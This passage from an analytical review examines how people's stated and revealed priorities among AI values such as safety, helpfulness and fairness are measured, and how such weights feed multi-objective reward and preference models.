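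That even split comes partly from averaging over settings. Across the three samples, participants favored performance for the clinic and the streaming service, and fairness for the bank and the marketing company. Liberal-leaning participants were more likely to choose fairness. A developer who concluded that the public weights fairness and performance equally would be wrong about many individuals, and perhaps about all four systems.

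People can rate two values as almost equally important and still mostly choose the same one when the two conflict. The predicted ratings for safety and transparency are 0.80 and 0.77, for example, yet majorities chose safety over transparency. If everyone gave safety a weight of 0.51 and transparency 0.49, and the two possible losses were equally large, everyone would choose safety. The percentage who choose a value shows how many people rank it higher, not how much more they care about it. The majorities for safety therefore don't show that people hide their real priorities when they rate importance.

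The tasks differ in more than format, too:

- The ratings covered seven values, but the conflicts covered only five pairs, which Jakesch and colleagues took from published discussions of trade-offs.
- The conflict questions named a cost, while the importance questions didn't mention one.
- Participants rated importance first, mostly for different systems from the ones in their conflict questions.
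- The conflict questions asked what developers should do, which isn't quite the same as how important a value is.

AI practitioners rated most of the values as less important than the representative sample did, and were more likely to include fairness among their five. The comparison with crowdworkers needs some care because the paper's text and its regression are inconsistent on fairness and performance. The text describes crowdworkers as less likely than the representative sample to prioritize performance, but the coefficient indicates that they were more likely to.

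### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Both surveys predate ChatGPT and were about systems that classify people or predict their behavior. More recent work covers more countries and, in some cases, chatbots.

In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran a discrete choice experiment with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Participants imagined a medical, financial or educational use of AI and made 11 choices, each between two systems. Each system displayed four of 11 principles. On average, privacy had the largest coefficient (0.23), followed by justice and fairness (0.18) and transparency (0.16), relative to solidarity, which was fixed at zero.

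These differences are small in practice. If two systems differ only in that one has privacy and the other has solidarity, people should choose the one with privacy about 56 percent of the time. This average again combines groups with very different preferences. The 13 percent of participants whom the researchers call privacy-centric should choose it 83 percent of the time. Another 8 percent cared mostly about avoiding harm. About a third were "balanced moderates", who valued most of the principles to some extent.

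The largest group, 47 percent, had coefficients between 0 and 0.10 for every principle. Carroll and colleagues call these people "ethically disengaged". But every system displayed exactly four principles, so the choices show only whether someone prefers one principle to another. A person who cares deeply and equally about all 11 has no reason to prefer either system, so they would get coefficients near zero, as would someone who cares about none of them or clicked at random. The German survey separates these cases better because its complete card shows how much people value having all the principles.

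For the same reason, the coefficients can't be turned into shares as the German ones can. Adding the same number to all 11 would leave every predicted choice unchanged but make the shares more equal. The experiment can show that privacy matters more than solidarity on average, but not whether it matters twice or ten times as much.

Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, asked about objectives closer to those of a chatbot: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. Their 1,649 American participants saw ten scenarios, one for each pair of values. In one, a user with little money saved asks for a resignation letter after a bad day at work. The helpful option is to talk through the consequences first, and the option that respects autonomy is to write the letter as requested. Participants saw each scenario twice with the options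 reversed, and an answer counted only if they chose the same value both times.

Each person's profile is the share of their consistent choices that went to each value. The average profile is close to equal, with about 0.20 for each of four values and 0.16 for equity. But individuals differed widely in which value they chose most often. Safety came first for 33 percent of participants, honesty for 23 percent, autonomy for 19 percent, helpfulness for 18 percent and equity for 8 percent.

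These profiles aren't weights, though. Each value appears in only four of the ten pairs, so no value can score above 0.40 for someone who answers all ten. Anyone who follows a firm ranking throughout gets a profile of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, whether their real weights are nearly equal or far apart, so the method understates strong preferences and exaggerates weak ones.

The first-place rankings are also uncertain. Among people who put safety first, its average lead over their second value was 0.08. A lead of one win is at least 0.10, so at least a fifth of these people must have had a tie for first. Each pair of values was tested with only one scenario, and a different scenario about the same two values could easily have changed the winner. Mitic and colleagues also found that participants took about nine seconds longer on pairs they answered inconsistently, which the researchers interpret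 as indifference. If that's right, dropping those answers removes cases where people considered two values about equally important.

Researchers can also let people describe what they want without giving them a list, so that respondents have no equal weight of 1/K to start from. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) classified the values that people mentioned in such descriptions. The results were far from equal, with truthfulness in 49 percent of responses, the next most common category in 23 percent, and nine categories in none.

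However, the researchers needed their own list of categories to classify the answers, and it separates "Helpful, Friendship & Love", at 23 percent, from "Utility", at 22 percent. A single category for being useful might have had a share much closer to that of truthfulness. Mentions also measure what comes to mind, which may differ from what people would refuse to give up. Someone who doesn't mention safety may take it for granted.

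## Rater data: stated importance and what raters reward

The surveys in the previous section mostly asked about imagined systems and situations. Some researchers have asked people what matters to them and also had them rate actual AI responses. An analyst can then fit weights to the ratings and compare these revealed weights with the stated ones. If people have an equalizing bias, the stated weights should be closer to equal than the revealed ones.

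### Comparisons from before AI

Psychologists were comparing stated and revealed weights long before chatbots existed. They usually trace the claim that stated weights are closer to equal than revealed ones to Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971), *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing*. On this view, people overstate their use of minor attributes and understate their reliance on the few that dominate their judgements. Those who think people know their own weights better often cite Reilly and Doherty (1992), *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*. John and Edwards (1978) had already written, in *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights*, that recent studies had not confirmed the low opinion of stated weights common a few years earlier.

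One way to test self-insight is to show people several sets of weights and ask which set is theirs. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* reports a test in which 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from a collection that included their colleagues'. They were no better at recognising the policies they had stated than the ones researchers had derived statistically from their decisions. If the doctors had known how they made decisions and the derived policies had been inaccurate, they should have recognised their stated policies more easily.

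Another test is to teach people a hidden formula and then ask them for its weights. John and Edwards did this with nine students, who estimated the prices of 100 imaginary diamonds from ratings of four attributes and saw the true price after each estimate. The formula gave cut a weight of 0.27, color 0.07, clarity 0.13 and carat weight 0.53. Afterwards the students stated weights using SMART, the format that starts by giving the least important attribute 10 points. Prices calculated from the stated weights had a median correlation of 0.94 with prices calculated from the true ones, whereas equal weights would have given a correlation of 0.76. Three of the nine students stated weights that didn't fit their own price estimates.

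Most of these students clearly weren't just answering 1/K. But even with a correlation of 0.94, their stated weights could be much closer to equal than their true weights. If a student's answers were halfway between the true weights and equal ones (*a* = 0.5 in the anchoring formula), the stated weights would be 0.26, 0.16, 0.19 and 0.39. The ratio of the largest to the smallest would drop from 8 to 2.5, but the correlation would still be about 0.95.

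John and Edwards also discuss a similar experiment by Schmitt, in which participants did state nearly equal weights, with the largest at most about twice the smallest. A regression on the true outcomes gave much less equal weights, for example 0.63, −0.15, 0.16 and 0.40 in a problem with four attributes. The stated weights still reproduced the right totals as well as weights fitted to the participants' own judgements did, but Schmitt's attributes were so strongly correlated that almost any weights would have. John and Edwards suggest that the participants' weights resembled the simple correlations between each attribute and the outcome, which ranged only from 0.42 to 0.53. If so, the participants may have sensibly estimated how well each attribute goes with a good outcome, when the researcher wanted to know how much it adds if the others stay the same.

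Revealed weights can also be wrong. In a second experiment, John and Edwards used a price formula that gave color a weight of 60 and clarity a weight of 20, and the two attributes were correlated at 0.86. An ordinary regression on the 100 true prices gave clarity a negative weight. Those prices involved no human judgement, so the regression alone exaggerated the difference between the two weights.

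Ordinary sampling error has a similar effect. Suppose a rater's true weights on three objectives are a third each, and the estimate of each weight has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates will then average about 0.17, although the true gap is zero. A researcher who finds that stated weights are flatter than revealed ones therefore has to rule out noise in the revealed weights before concluding that people stated their weights too evenly.

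The second experiment also included four students whose diamonds had competing attributes. Diamonds with good color tended to have bad clarity, and cut and carat weight were opposed in the same way. Equal weights predicted these prices poorly, with a correlation of 0.28. The students' own estimates were also harder to explain with any set of weights, and their stated weights generally matched the true ones less well. Four students are far too few to settle anything, but this condition most resembles a trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

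### Turning importance scores into weights

PRISM is the main dataset that links stated preferences to ratings of AI responses. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, in late 2023. Participants first used sliders from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree) to rate their agreement with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses." Kirk and colleagues hid the numbers from participants to avoid anchoring.

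Most participants (1,396) then had conversations with AI models, usually about six each. In each conversation, they wrote an opening prompt, received answers from up to four of 21 models, and rated each answer from "terrible" to "perfect" on another slider without visible numbers.

The questions after each conversation also covered seven of the attributes in the survey. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports the average importance scores of those 1,396 people. Dividing each score by the total of 545.6 gives the first column of weights below.

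| Attribute | Average importance | Weight | Weight if 50 counts as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects my values | 54.2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Creativity | 69.8 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Diversity of viewpoints | 76.0 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Safety | 80.5 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Fluency | 86.8 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Factuality | 88.7 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Helpfulness | 89.6 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Equal weighting would give each of the seven attributes a weight of 0.14. The weights in the first column run from 0.10 to 0.16, and their relative entropy is 0.99. From these weights alone, people might seem to care about the attributes almost equally.

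The format makes that result likely whatever people's actual priorities are. Unlike point allocation, independent sliders let respondents rate every attribute as important. If someone scores every attribute between 50 and 100, no weight can be more than twice as large as another.

The weights also depend on which score counts as zero importance. The sliders measured agreement, so a score of 50 presumably means that the person neither agrees nor disagrees that the attribute is important. An analyst could reasonably treat 50 as zero importance and subtract it from every average before dividing. The last column shows the result, with helpfulness getting over nine times the weight of values instead of 1.7 times. Participants never said which zero point they had in mind, and someone can strongly agree that two things are important while caring much more about one of them. The scores can therefore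 support a ranking of the averages, but not an estimate of how much of one attribute people would trade for another.

In PRISM, only 33 of the 1,396 people (about 2 percent) gave all seven attributes the same score, so most of the near-equal ratings were not exactly equal. More people may consider the attributes equally important, because the sliders hid their numbers. Someone trying to give seven equal answers would probably miss by a point or two unless they dragged every slider to the end.

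Scores also varied more for safety, with a standard deviation of 25 points, than for helpfulness, with 14, so a fair number of people must have scored safety far below the average. Scores for values were spread almost symmetrically around 54. Many people may be lukewarm about an AI system sharing their values, but if the sliders started in the middle, some may have barely moved this one. The order of the questions seems to have made little difference. Each participant saw the attributes in random order, and Chen and colleagues found that scores shifted by at most 1.4 points between positions.

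After each conversation, participants rated how important the same attributes had been in choosing their favorite response. Normalising the average ratings gives weights from 0.12 to 0.16, even closer to equal than before. Safety's average importance rating was 72.1, lower than in the survey, although participants rated the chosen responses 85.1 for safety itself. A swing weight for safety should be lower if most of the available responses were about equally safe. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between these later importance ratings and the survey answers.

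### Stated priorities and the ratings

A weak correlation could mean that people don't know what they reward, or that the researchers did not measure what people had in mind. Chen and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations using 29,347 of the PRISM ratings.

Chen and colleagues measured twelve features of each response's text. Seven were stand-ins for the attributes in the survey. For factuality they counted numbers and capitalised words, for safety they counted cautionary phrases such as "seek professional help", and for helpfulness they measured how similar the response was to the prompt. The other five, including length, had no counterpart in the survey. They then estimated how each feature affected the ratings, comparing only responses to the same prompt so that easy questions and generous raters wouldn't distort the weights.

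The revealed weights were far from equal. A one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with 5.56 more rating points out of 100, and the same increase in similarity to the prompt with 3.69 more. Refusals and disclaimers were associated with ratings 2.14 points lower, while cautionary phrases made almost no difference (0.05). The preference for length may not apply to the much longer answers that chatbots often give now. Kirk and colleagues had told the models to keep to about 50 words, and nearly 13 percent of the responses broke off mid-sentence.

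Chen and colleagues next asked whether people who considered an attribute more important also rewarded it more. They let the weight of attribute *k* vary from person to person:

$$\text{weight for person } i = \beta_k + \gamma_k S_{ik}$$

Here β is the attribute's weight for a person who finds it of average importance, and *S* is the person's stated priority for it, relative to their other priorities. If people reward what they say matters to them, γ should be positive.

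With the text measures, γ averaged 0.09 over the seven attributes, which is not significantly different from zero (*p* = 0.30). Taken at face value, this estimate means that someone who considers an attribute much more important than the others gives its text measure practically the same weight as everyone else does. The largest effect was 0.69, for helpfulness, but it was not significant after correcting for the seven tests.

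The result changed when Chen and colleagues measured each of the 21 models by how factual, safe, creative and so on other participants had found its responses. People who prioritized an attribute gave higher ratings to models that others had found strong on it, and γ averaged 0.93 (*p* < 0.001). A measure that combined all twelve text features to best predict people's perceptions gave an intermediate result.

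| Measure of the attributes | Average γ, estimated separately | Average γ, all three together |
|---|---|---|
| One text feature per attribute | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Combination of text features | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Other participants' view of the model | 0.93 | 0.85 |

People's priorities contained some information about the specific attributes they named. The models' seven reputations were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.92, so the third measure could have captured only general quality. But when Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the reputation for a different attribute, γ averaged −0.06. With the original pairings, γ was still 0.29, clearly above zero, after they removed general quality from the reputations.

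### What a poor match can mean

The low figure for the text measures is about what one would expect if people knew their priorities but the measures were bad. Suppose people reward an attribute as they perceive it with a γ of 0.93, and a text feature has a correlation of only 0.1 with that perception. A researcher who uses the text feature instead should find a γ of about 0.1 × 0.93, or 0.09. These numbers are only illustrative, because reputations of models aren't the same as perceptions of single responses. Still, once Chen and colleagues accounted for the other features, the text features for factuality (which included capital letters), safety and helpfulness had almost no relation to how factual, safe or helpful people found the responses.

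Raters may also have poor self-knowledge. A model's reputation averages many raters' opinions of many responses, so it is a more reliable measure than any feature of a single text, which may explain some of the difference between 0.09 and 0.93. The reputations are also based only on responses that people chose as their favorites.

Participants' comments suggest that people know more about what they reward when they can describe it concretely. Chen and colleagues searched the written feedback for requests for shorter or longer answers. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and people who had asked for longer ones gave it more. This was also true when the analysis used only requests from earlier conversations, so the comments weren't just reactions to the responses whose ratings they predicted.

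Someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would have an estimated length weight about 6 points lower than someone who never asked, enough to cancel out the average preference for longer answers. This is an extrapolation, since the search found requests for shorter answers from only 7 percent of participants. The search also missed roughly four out of five such requests. The relative priorities from the survey added no detectable information about the length weight, as expected, since the survey didn't ask about length.

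The reasons people gave for their choices follow a similar pattern. People who said they chose a response because it was factual usually also rated it as factual, but both answers were only weakly related to measured differences between the texts. They gave both answers in the same sitting, after picking a favorite, so they may partly have been justifying their choice. Longer responses also tended to seem more factual to them, so someone can sincerely say they reward factuality and still reward length.

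This is also a reason not to treat revealed weights as a person's true preferences. A rater who can't check the facts may have to judge a response by its length or confident tone, and might be unhappy to learn that they had rewarded those qualities. Their stated weight on factuality may then be closer to what they would endorse, even if the revealed weights better predict their next rating.

### What the match cannot show about equalizing bias

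Even the positive result doesn't show whether the stated weights were too equal, because Chen and colleagues calculated the relative priorities by subtracting each person's average importance score and dividing by that person's standard deviation. This is a sensible way to compare someone who scores everything above 80 with someone who uses the whole scale, but it removes any difference in spread.

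Suppose one person gives factuality 90 and the other six attributes 80 each, while another gives factuality 70 and the others 30 each. The first person's normalised weights are 0.16 for factuality and 0.14 for each of the others, which is almost equal weighting. The second person's are 0.28 and 0.12. After the subtraction and division, the two people have identical priorities.

Halving all the gaps between a person's weights would likewise change nothing in this analysis. So people could have a severe equalizing bias even if their relative priorities match their ratings well, and a poor match isn't evidence of that bias. Chen and colleagues also tried importance scores without this adjustment and got a similar average for the text measures, 0.11, but that too tests whether higher stated importance goes with higher reward, not whether the stated differences are large enough.

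A direct test would need stated and revealed weights for the same attributes on the same scales. Independent annotators could score every PRISM response for factuality, safety and the other attributes, and a researcher could then estimate how much ratings rise as each attribute goes from its worst level to its best. The stated weights would have to refer to those same levels, which the PRISM sliders didn't include.

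### Too few ratings per person

It is also very hard to estimate an individual's revealed weights from six conversations. Chen and colleagues found good evidence that people differ in how much they reward length. The average weight on length was 0.23, and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If the weights follow a normal distribution, around 9 percent of people prefer shorter responses.

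But it's harder to identify those people. When Chen and colleagues randomly split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights separately for each half, the two estimates correlated at an average of 0.02 across all the features. Correlations were nearly as low in simulations where people really did differ by the estimated amount. The reasons people reported for their choices were far more consistent, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.76 for the two halves. That doesn't show the reports are more accurate, because people can repeat the same wrong explanation every time, and a few ratings can be too noisy to reveal a real preference.

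People's weights also varied with the conversation. On controversial topics, they gave more weight to response length and less to similarity with the prompt. They also gave length more weight after longer prompts. A single set of weights per person is therefore a simplification, even if estimated perfectly.

These difficulties show up in how little personal information helps to predict choices. A pooled model, with the same weights for everyone, correctly predicted which of two responses a person would rate higher 65.8 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues then added different kinds of information about the person:

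| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Written requests and comments from other conversations | +0.13 |
| The person's past ratings of the same models | +0.13 |
| Stated priorities, applied to the models' reputations | +0.02 |
| Feature weights fitted to the person's other ratings | −0.02 |
| Stated priorities, applied to the text features | −0.23 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
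| Better pooled model, no personal information | +1.11 |

With the best personal information, the model got 13 more comparisons right out of every 10,000. A more flexible pooled model, which could pick up interactions between features, got 111 more right without any information about the individual. Only the written comments produced a gain whose confidence interval excluded zero, and Chen and colleagues did not correct the intervals for multiple testing.

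The results suggest that, with this little data per person, one set of weights fitted to everybody's ratings predicts choices about as well as weights adjusted to what each person says. This doesn't justify ignoring stated priorities and weighting everything equally, because the pooled model's fitted weights were very unequal. The comparison also covers all pairs of responses with different ratings, including many in which one response may simply have been better. Stated priorities could matter more when objectives conflict, but Chen and colleagues did not test those cases separately.

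## How weights shape multi-objective preference models

Once developers have a set of weights, stated or estimated, they can build it into a reward model, which scores AI responses. Developers use these scores to train another model or to choose among its responses. Many reward models produce only an overall score, but a multi-objective preference model scores each objective separately and then combines the scores using explicit weights, which a developer can set equal.

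### From scores to a preference

The scores on each objective may come from human raters or from another model. Under the additive model, A's lead over B is the weighted sum of the differences *x* between A's scores and B's:

$$L = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_K x_K$$

The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, converts the lead into the probability that a person prefers A:

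$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-cL}}$$

A lead of zero gives 50 percent, and the constant *c* sets how quickly the probability moves away from 50 percent as the lead grows. With *c* = 10, a lead of 0.05 gives 62 percent.

Developers can generate several responses to a prompt, keep the one with the highest weighted total, and train a model to imitate it. They can also use the total as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. Even a small error in the weights changes what the model learns if training uses the totals or probabilities themselves. If training uses only the winning response, a small error has no effect until it changes which response wins.

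### A pull towards equal weights

Suppose response A scores 0.6 higher than response B on helpfulness, 0.1 higher on truthfulness and 0.5 lower on harmlessness. Equal weights give A a lead of (0.6 + 0.1 − 0.5)/3 ≈ 0.067. A rater whose weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 prefers B, because the weighted difference is 0.18 + 0.02 − 0.25 = −0.05.

Now suppose the rater's stated weights drift towards equality, as in the anchoring formula, where *a* is the share of the answer that comes from an even split. The lead rises linearly from −0.05 at *a* = 0 to +0.067 at *a* = 1. It crosses zero at *a* = 0.05/(0.05 + 0.067), or about 43 percent.

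| Pull towards equality (*a*) | Stated weights | A's lead | Probability that A is preferred, with *c* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30, 0.20, 0.50 | −0.050 | 38% |
| 0.25 | 0.31, 0.23, 0.46 | −0.021 | 45% |
| 0.50 | 0.32, 0.27, 0.42 | +0.008 | 52% |
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | +0.067 | 66% |

At *a* = 0.5, the stated weights still rank harmlessness first and truthfulness last, so the rater would probably recognise them as their own, but the model picks the response the rater would reject.

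This kind of reversal can happen only if the rater's own weights and equal weights rank different responses first, and how often they do depends on the scores. If the score differences are normally distributed, two sets of weights give different winners in a share arccos(*r*)/π of comparisons, where *r* is the correlation between their weighted score differences. When the three objectives vary equally and independently, this rater's own weights and equal weights give different winners in 11 percent of comparisons. A pull of *a* = 0.5 changes the winner in 5 to 6 percent.

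Both figures are larger when the objectives compete. If each pair of objectives has a correlation of −0.4, equal weights pick a different winner than the rater's own weights in 25 percent of comparisons, and a pull of 0.5 changes the winner in 10 percent. To judge whether equalizing bias matters for a model, a developer therefore needs to know how the objectives correlate in the model's data as well as how strong the bias is.

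### Equal weights on unequal scores

An objective's influence on which response wins depends on its weight multiplied by the spread of its scores. Suppose the score differences between responses have a standard deviation of 0.3 for helpfulness, 0.1 for truthfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. If each objective has a weight of one third, helpfulness has three times as much influence as truthfulness. The developer would get the same winners by dividing each objective's score differences by their standard deviation and using weights of 0.50, 0.17 and 0.33.

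Automated scores make this easy to overlook because nobody has to choose their spread. One scoring model may use the whole scale while another scores almost every response between 0.7 and 0.8. Developers could standardise the scores before weighting them, but that can magnify trivial differences, as stretching the price scale did in Monat's example of the three cars.

### Declared and fitted weights

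Developers or raters can declare the weights, or an analyst can fit them to overall preferences. To fit them, the analyst collects comparisons in which people named a winner, and lists the winner's scores minus the loser's in a vector *x* for each comparison *i*. The fitted coefficients are those that make the observed choices most probable:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\max_\beta \sum_i \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \cdot x_i}}$$

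The coefficients don't have to sum to one. If they are all positive, their sum is the constant *c* in the Bradley-Terry formula, and dividing each coefficient by that sum gives a weight.

Two results are enough to fit a model with two objectives. Suppose people choose A 80 percent of the time when it is 0.2 better on helpfulness and equal on safety. The log odds are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so the coefficient for helpfulness is 1.39/0.2 = 6.9. If A is also 0.2 worse on safety and people choose it 40 percent of the time, the log odds are −0.41, which makes the coefficient for safety about 9.0. Dividing each coefficient by their sum gives weights of 0.44 for helpfulness and 0.56 for safety.

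Fitting the weights avoids asking respondents for numbers, so they have no even split to start from. But fitted weights have the same weaknesses as other revealed weights, including instability when the scores are correlated.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) review rewards built from written criteria and report that developers usually set the weights by hand or estimate them from preferences over a small, fixed set of attributes.

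Another method is to ask people to choose between two options, designed so that each answer narrows down the weights as much as possible. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose this for reinforcement learning in general, with examples from driving. Each answer rules out the weights that would have favoured the other option, and the next question cuts the remaining set roughly in half. With two objectives, five answers that each halve the range would narrow a weight to an interval about 0.03 wide.

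The questions can be hypothetical, so the analyst can construct exactly the trade-off needed. If the analyst starts by allowing every nonnegative weight, the centre of the set is equal weighting, which serves as a first guess that the analyst corrects using the answers. However, the method relies on every answer being right. No question repeats an earlier one, so the answers can never contradict one another, which Shi and Knox count as an advantage. But this also means a careless answer can rule out the person's real weights without anyone noticing.

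### Equal weights and people's own choices

In the HUMAINE dataset, people compare AI systems on four criteria and name an overall winner, which allows a test of equal weights as a declared rule. The criteria cover task performance, communication style, interaction flow, and trust, ethics and safety. Pan and colleagues coded each criterion as +1, 0 or −1, so the equal-weight lead is a multiple of 0.25. They then varied the lead required to declare a winner under the rule. An error is a result opposite to the person's choice of overall winner.

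| Rule | Share of comparisons decided | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, lead of at least 0.25 | 87.8% | 1.94% |
| Equal weights, lead of at least 0.50 | 65.3% | 0.45% |
| Equal weights, lead of at least 0.75 | 37.4% | 0% |
| Equal weights, lead of 1.00 | 17.3% | 0% |
| Strict Pareto rule | 78.0% | 0.87% |

Requiring a lead of 0.50 halves the error rate of the strict Pareto rule but leaves more comparisons undecided. Unlike the Pareto rule, the 0.50 threshold does not decide a comparison in which one system is better on a single criterion and tied on the rest, but it does decide one in which three criteria favour one system and the fourth favours the other.

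The error counts for these rules can be combined to show where equal weights go wrong:

| Criteria for and against the equal-weight winner | Comparisons with a named winner | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or four for, none against | 11,255 | 0 | 0% |
| Two for, none against | 7,395 | 59 | 0.8% |
| One for, none against | 3,787 | 137 | 3.6% |
| Three for, one against | 723 | 28 | 3.9% |
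| Two for, one against | 2,002 | 263 | 13.1% |

In the first three rows, any set of positive weights gives the same winner. The last two rows, where the objectives conflict, contain only 11 percent of the comparisons but 60 percent of the errors.

The overall error rate is therefore low, at 1.94 percent, because there are few conflicts. The error rate is 10.7 percent in the conflicts that equal weights decide and 0.87 percent elsewhere. If conflicts made up half of the comparisons and these two rates stayed the same, the overall error rate would be 5.8 percent. Conflicts can be far more common in training data than in HUMAINE. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* that the better summary was the longer one in 60 percent of 92,858 pairs of Reddit post summaries, so quality and conciseness conflicted in those pairs.

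Equal weights also avoid some errors by producing ties, as they did in 1,681 HUMAINE comparisons where the person named a winner. Breaking these ties with a coin toss would get about half of them wrong and raise the overall error rate to 4.9 percent.

People seem to give some criteria more weight than others. Pan and colleagues tested a set of permitted weights that allows trust, ethics and safety up to 0.55 of the total and every other criterion up to 0.40. Under these weights, three criteria can outweigh any single criterion except safety. The error counts imply that people sided with safety against the other three criteria in 14 of 225 cases (6.2 percent), and with some other single criterion against the rest in 14 of 498 cases (2.8 percent). These counts are small, and people usually favored the other three criteria even over safety.

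### Weights from a few choices

MultiPref's raters compare AI responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Pan and colleagues inferred each rater's weights from up to four earlier conflicts. They found weights that fit the choices of 78 of the 80 raters, but that count includes 14 whose choices contained no information about the direction of their weights, so any weights fitted. No fixed weights could explain the other two raters' choices.

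The newly decided cases also had a high error rate, and more information didn't reduce it:

| Maximum number of earlier conflicts used per rater | Errors in newly decided cases |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 61 (8.2%) |
| 2 | 12 of 89 (13.5%) |
| 4 | 16 of 106 (15.1%) |
| 8 | 16 of 95 (16.8%) |

The strict Pareto rule had an error rate of 0.7 percent on the same raters' comparisons. If each rater applied fixed weights consistently, verdicts based on their earlier choices should almost always be right. The errors suggest that the raters' choices were noisy, that their weights changed with the prompt, or that their preferences don't fit an additive model. The numbers are too small to show that accuracy gets worse with more choices. They also can't be compared directly with the 10.7 percent for equal weights, which comes from different people judging different criteria.

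Different people can also weigh the same scores differently. In 23 MultiPref comparisons, all four raters agreed on which response was better on each criterion, but the criteria conflicted. In seven of these, raters chose opposite overall winners. In four of the seven, raters who gave exactly the same scores disagreed about the winner. An additive model with one set of weights, equal or not, can't reproduce both choices.

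Wrong scores can cause many more errors than wrong weights. A preference model doesn't usually know what scores a particular user would give. Pan and colleagues simulated this by replacing each rater's scores with the average scores of the other three raters. They applied the strict Pareto rule, which needs no exact weights, to 2,707 comparisons that it could decide with either set of scores. The error rate was 0.6 percent with the rater's own scores and 28.8 percent with the averages. With the scores of one other rater, it was 29.9 percent on a slightly smaller set.

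Some of that gap may arise because raters adjust their own scores to fit the winner they have already chosen. But the gap is so large that a developer who replaces equal weights with carefully elicited ones could see little improvement if the scores come from someone whose judgement differs from the user's.

### Fitting weights to human votes

*REMOR* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2025), a project on automated peer review, trained one model with equal weights and another with weights fitted to human votes. It scored reviews of scientific papers on nine measures. Eight count how many sentences do things such as criticise, give examples or suggest solutions, relative to the length of the review. The ninth, METEOR, measures how closely the review's wording matches the paper's and is used to gauge relevance.

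The votes came from an earlier study in which people compared pairs of reviews, some by humans and some by AI, and said which was better overall. Taechoyotin and Acuna fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. A standard version had produced some negative weights, which they considered implausible, so they required all weights to be positive. They then scaled the weights to sum to nine:

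| Measure | Equal weights | Weights fitted to votes |
|---|---|---|
| METEOR (relevance) | 1 | 8.67 |
| Suggestions and solutions | 1 | 0.16 |
| Importance and relevance | 1 | 0.11 |
| Each of the other six | 1 | 0.01 |

The fitted weights are nearly as unequal as possible, with 96 percent of the total on one measure. The researchers set a minimum weight of 0.01 so that no measure would drop out completely, and six measures have that minimum.

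Part of the difference comes from the measures' scales. During training with equal weights, some measures peaked at about 0.8, others between 0.4 and 0.6, and a third group, which included METEOR, at about 0.1. A perfect METEOR score isn't desirable, because the review would have to repeat the whole paper. With equal weights, METEOR could add only about 0.1 to the reward, while the highest-scoring measures could add about 0.8, so METEOR needs a large coefficient to have much influence. Taechoyotin and Acuna suggest that these peaks could help future researchers put the measures on comparable scales.

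Scale explains only part of METEOR's large fitted weight. Under the fitted weights, METEOR contributes 0.87 at its peak of 0.1. The measure for suggestions and solutions contributes only about 0.07, based on its average of about 0.46 in reviews from the model trained with equal weights. The voters' choices evidently matched METEOR far more closely than they matched the other measures. They may have valued relevance, or something else that raises METEOR, such as a longer review with more of the paper's technical terms.

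Each model scored highest on the reward it was trained for. The equal-weight model had the highest equal-weight reward, 3.88, and the fitted-weight model had the highest vote-based reward, 0.67, so these scores can't settle which set of weights is better. The researchers read the reviews and found the equal-weight model's more substantive. They had also chosen the training examples for both models by their equal-weight scores, so the fitted-weight model didn't rely on the voters' weights alone.

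If people vote for reviews that closely follow the paper's wording but researchers want substantive criticism, fitted weights will give the researchers less of it. Equal weights worked better by the researchers' standard here, perhaps because seven or eight of the nine measures counted what they considered signs of a good review.

### Fitting weights to AI feedback

Gaebler and colleagues fitted weights to the judgements of AI models. They started from the constitution Anthropic published, a long document about how its Claude models should behave. They used a Claude model to turn it into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving overly harsh feedback, and selected 89 that varied enough in their experiments to be useful.

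Equal weights would be hard to defend for such a list. About 60 percent of the 329 criteria come from the sections on avoiding harm and being helpful, so those two sections would get about the same share of the total weight. That share depends on how finely each section is divided into criteria. The same problem arises when safety is split into two parts.

Gaebler and colleagues worked with three open-weight models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model scored a set of candidate responses on the 89 criteria. It also read the full constitution and picked the response that best followed it, then the best of the rest, until it had ranked them all. The researchers fitted the weights with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. At each step, the probability of picking response *y* from the remaining candidates is

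$$P(y) = \frac{e^{\beta \cdot \phi(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\beta \cdot \phi(y')}}$$

where φ(*y*) is the list of the response's scores and β contains the weights.

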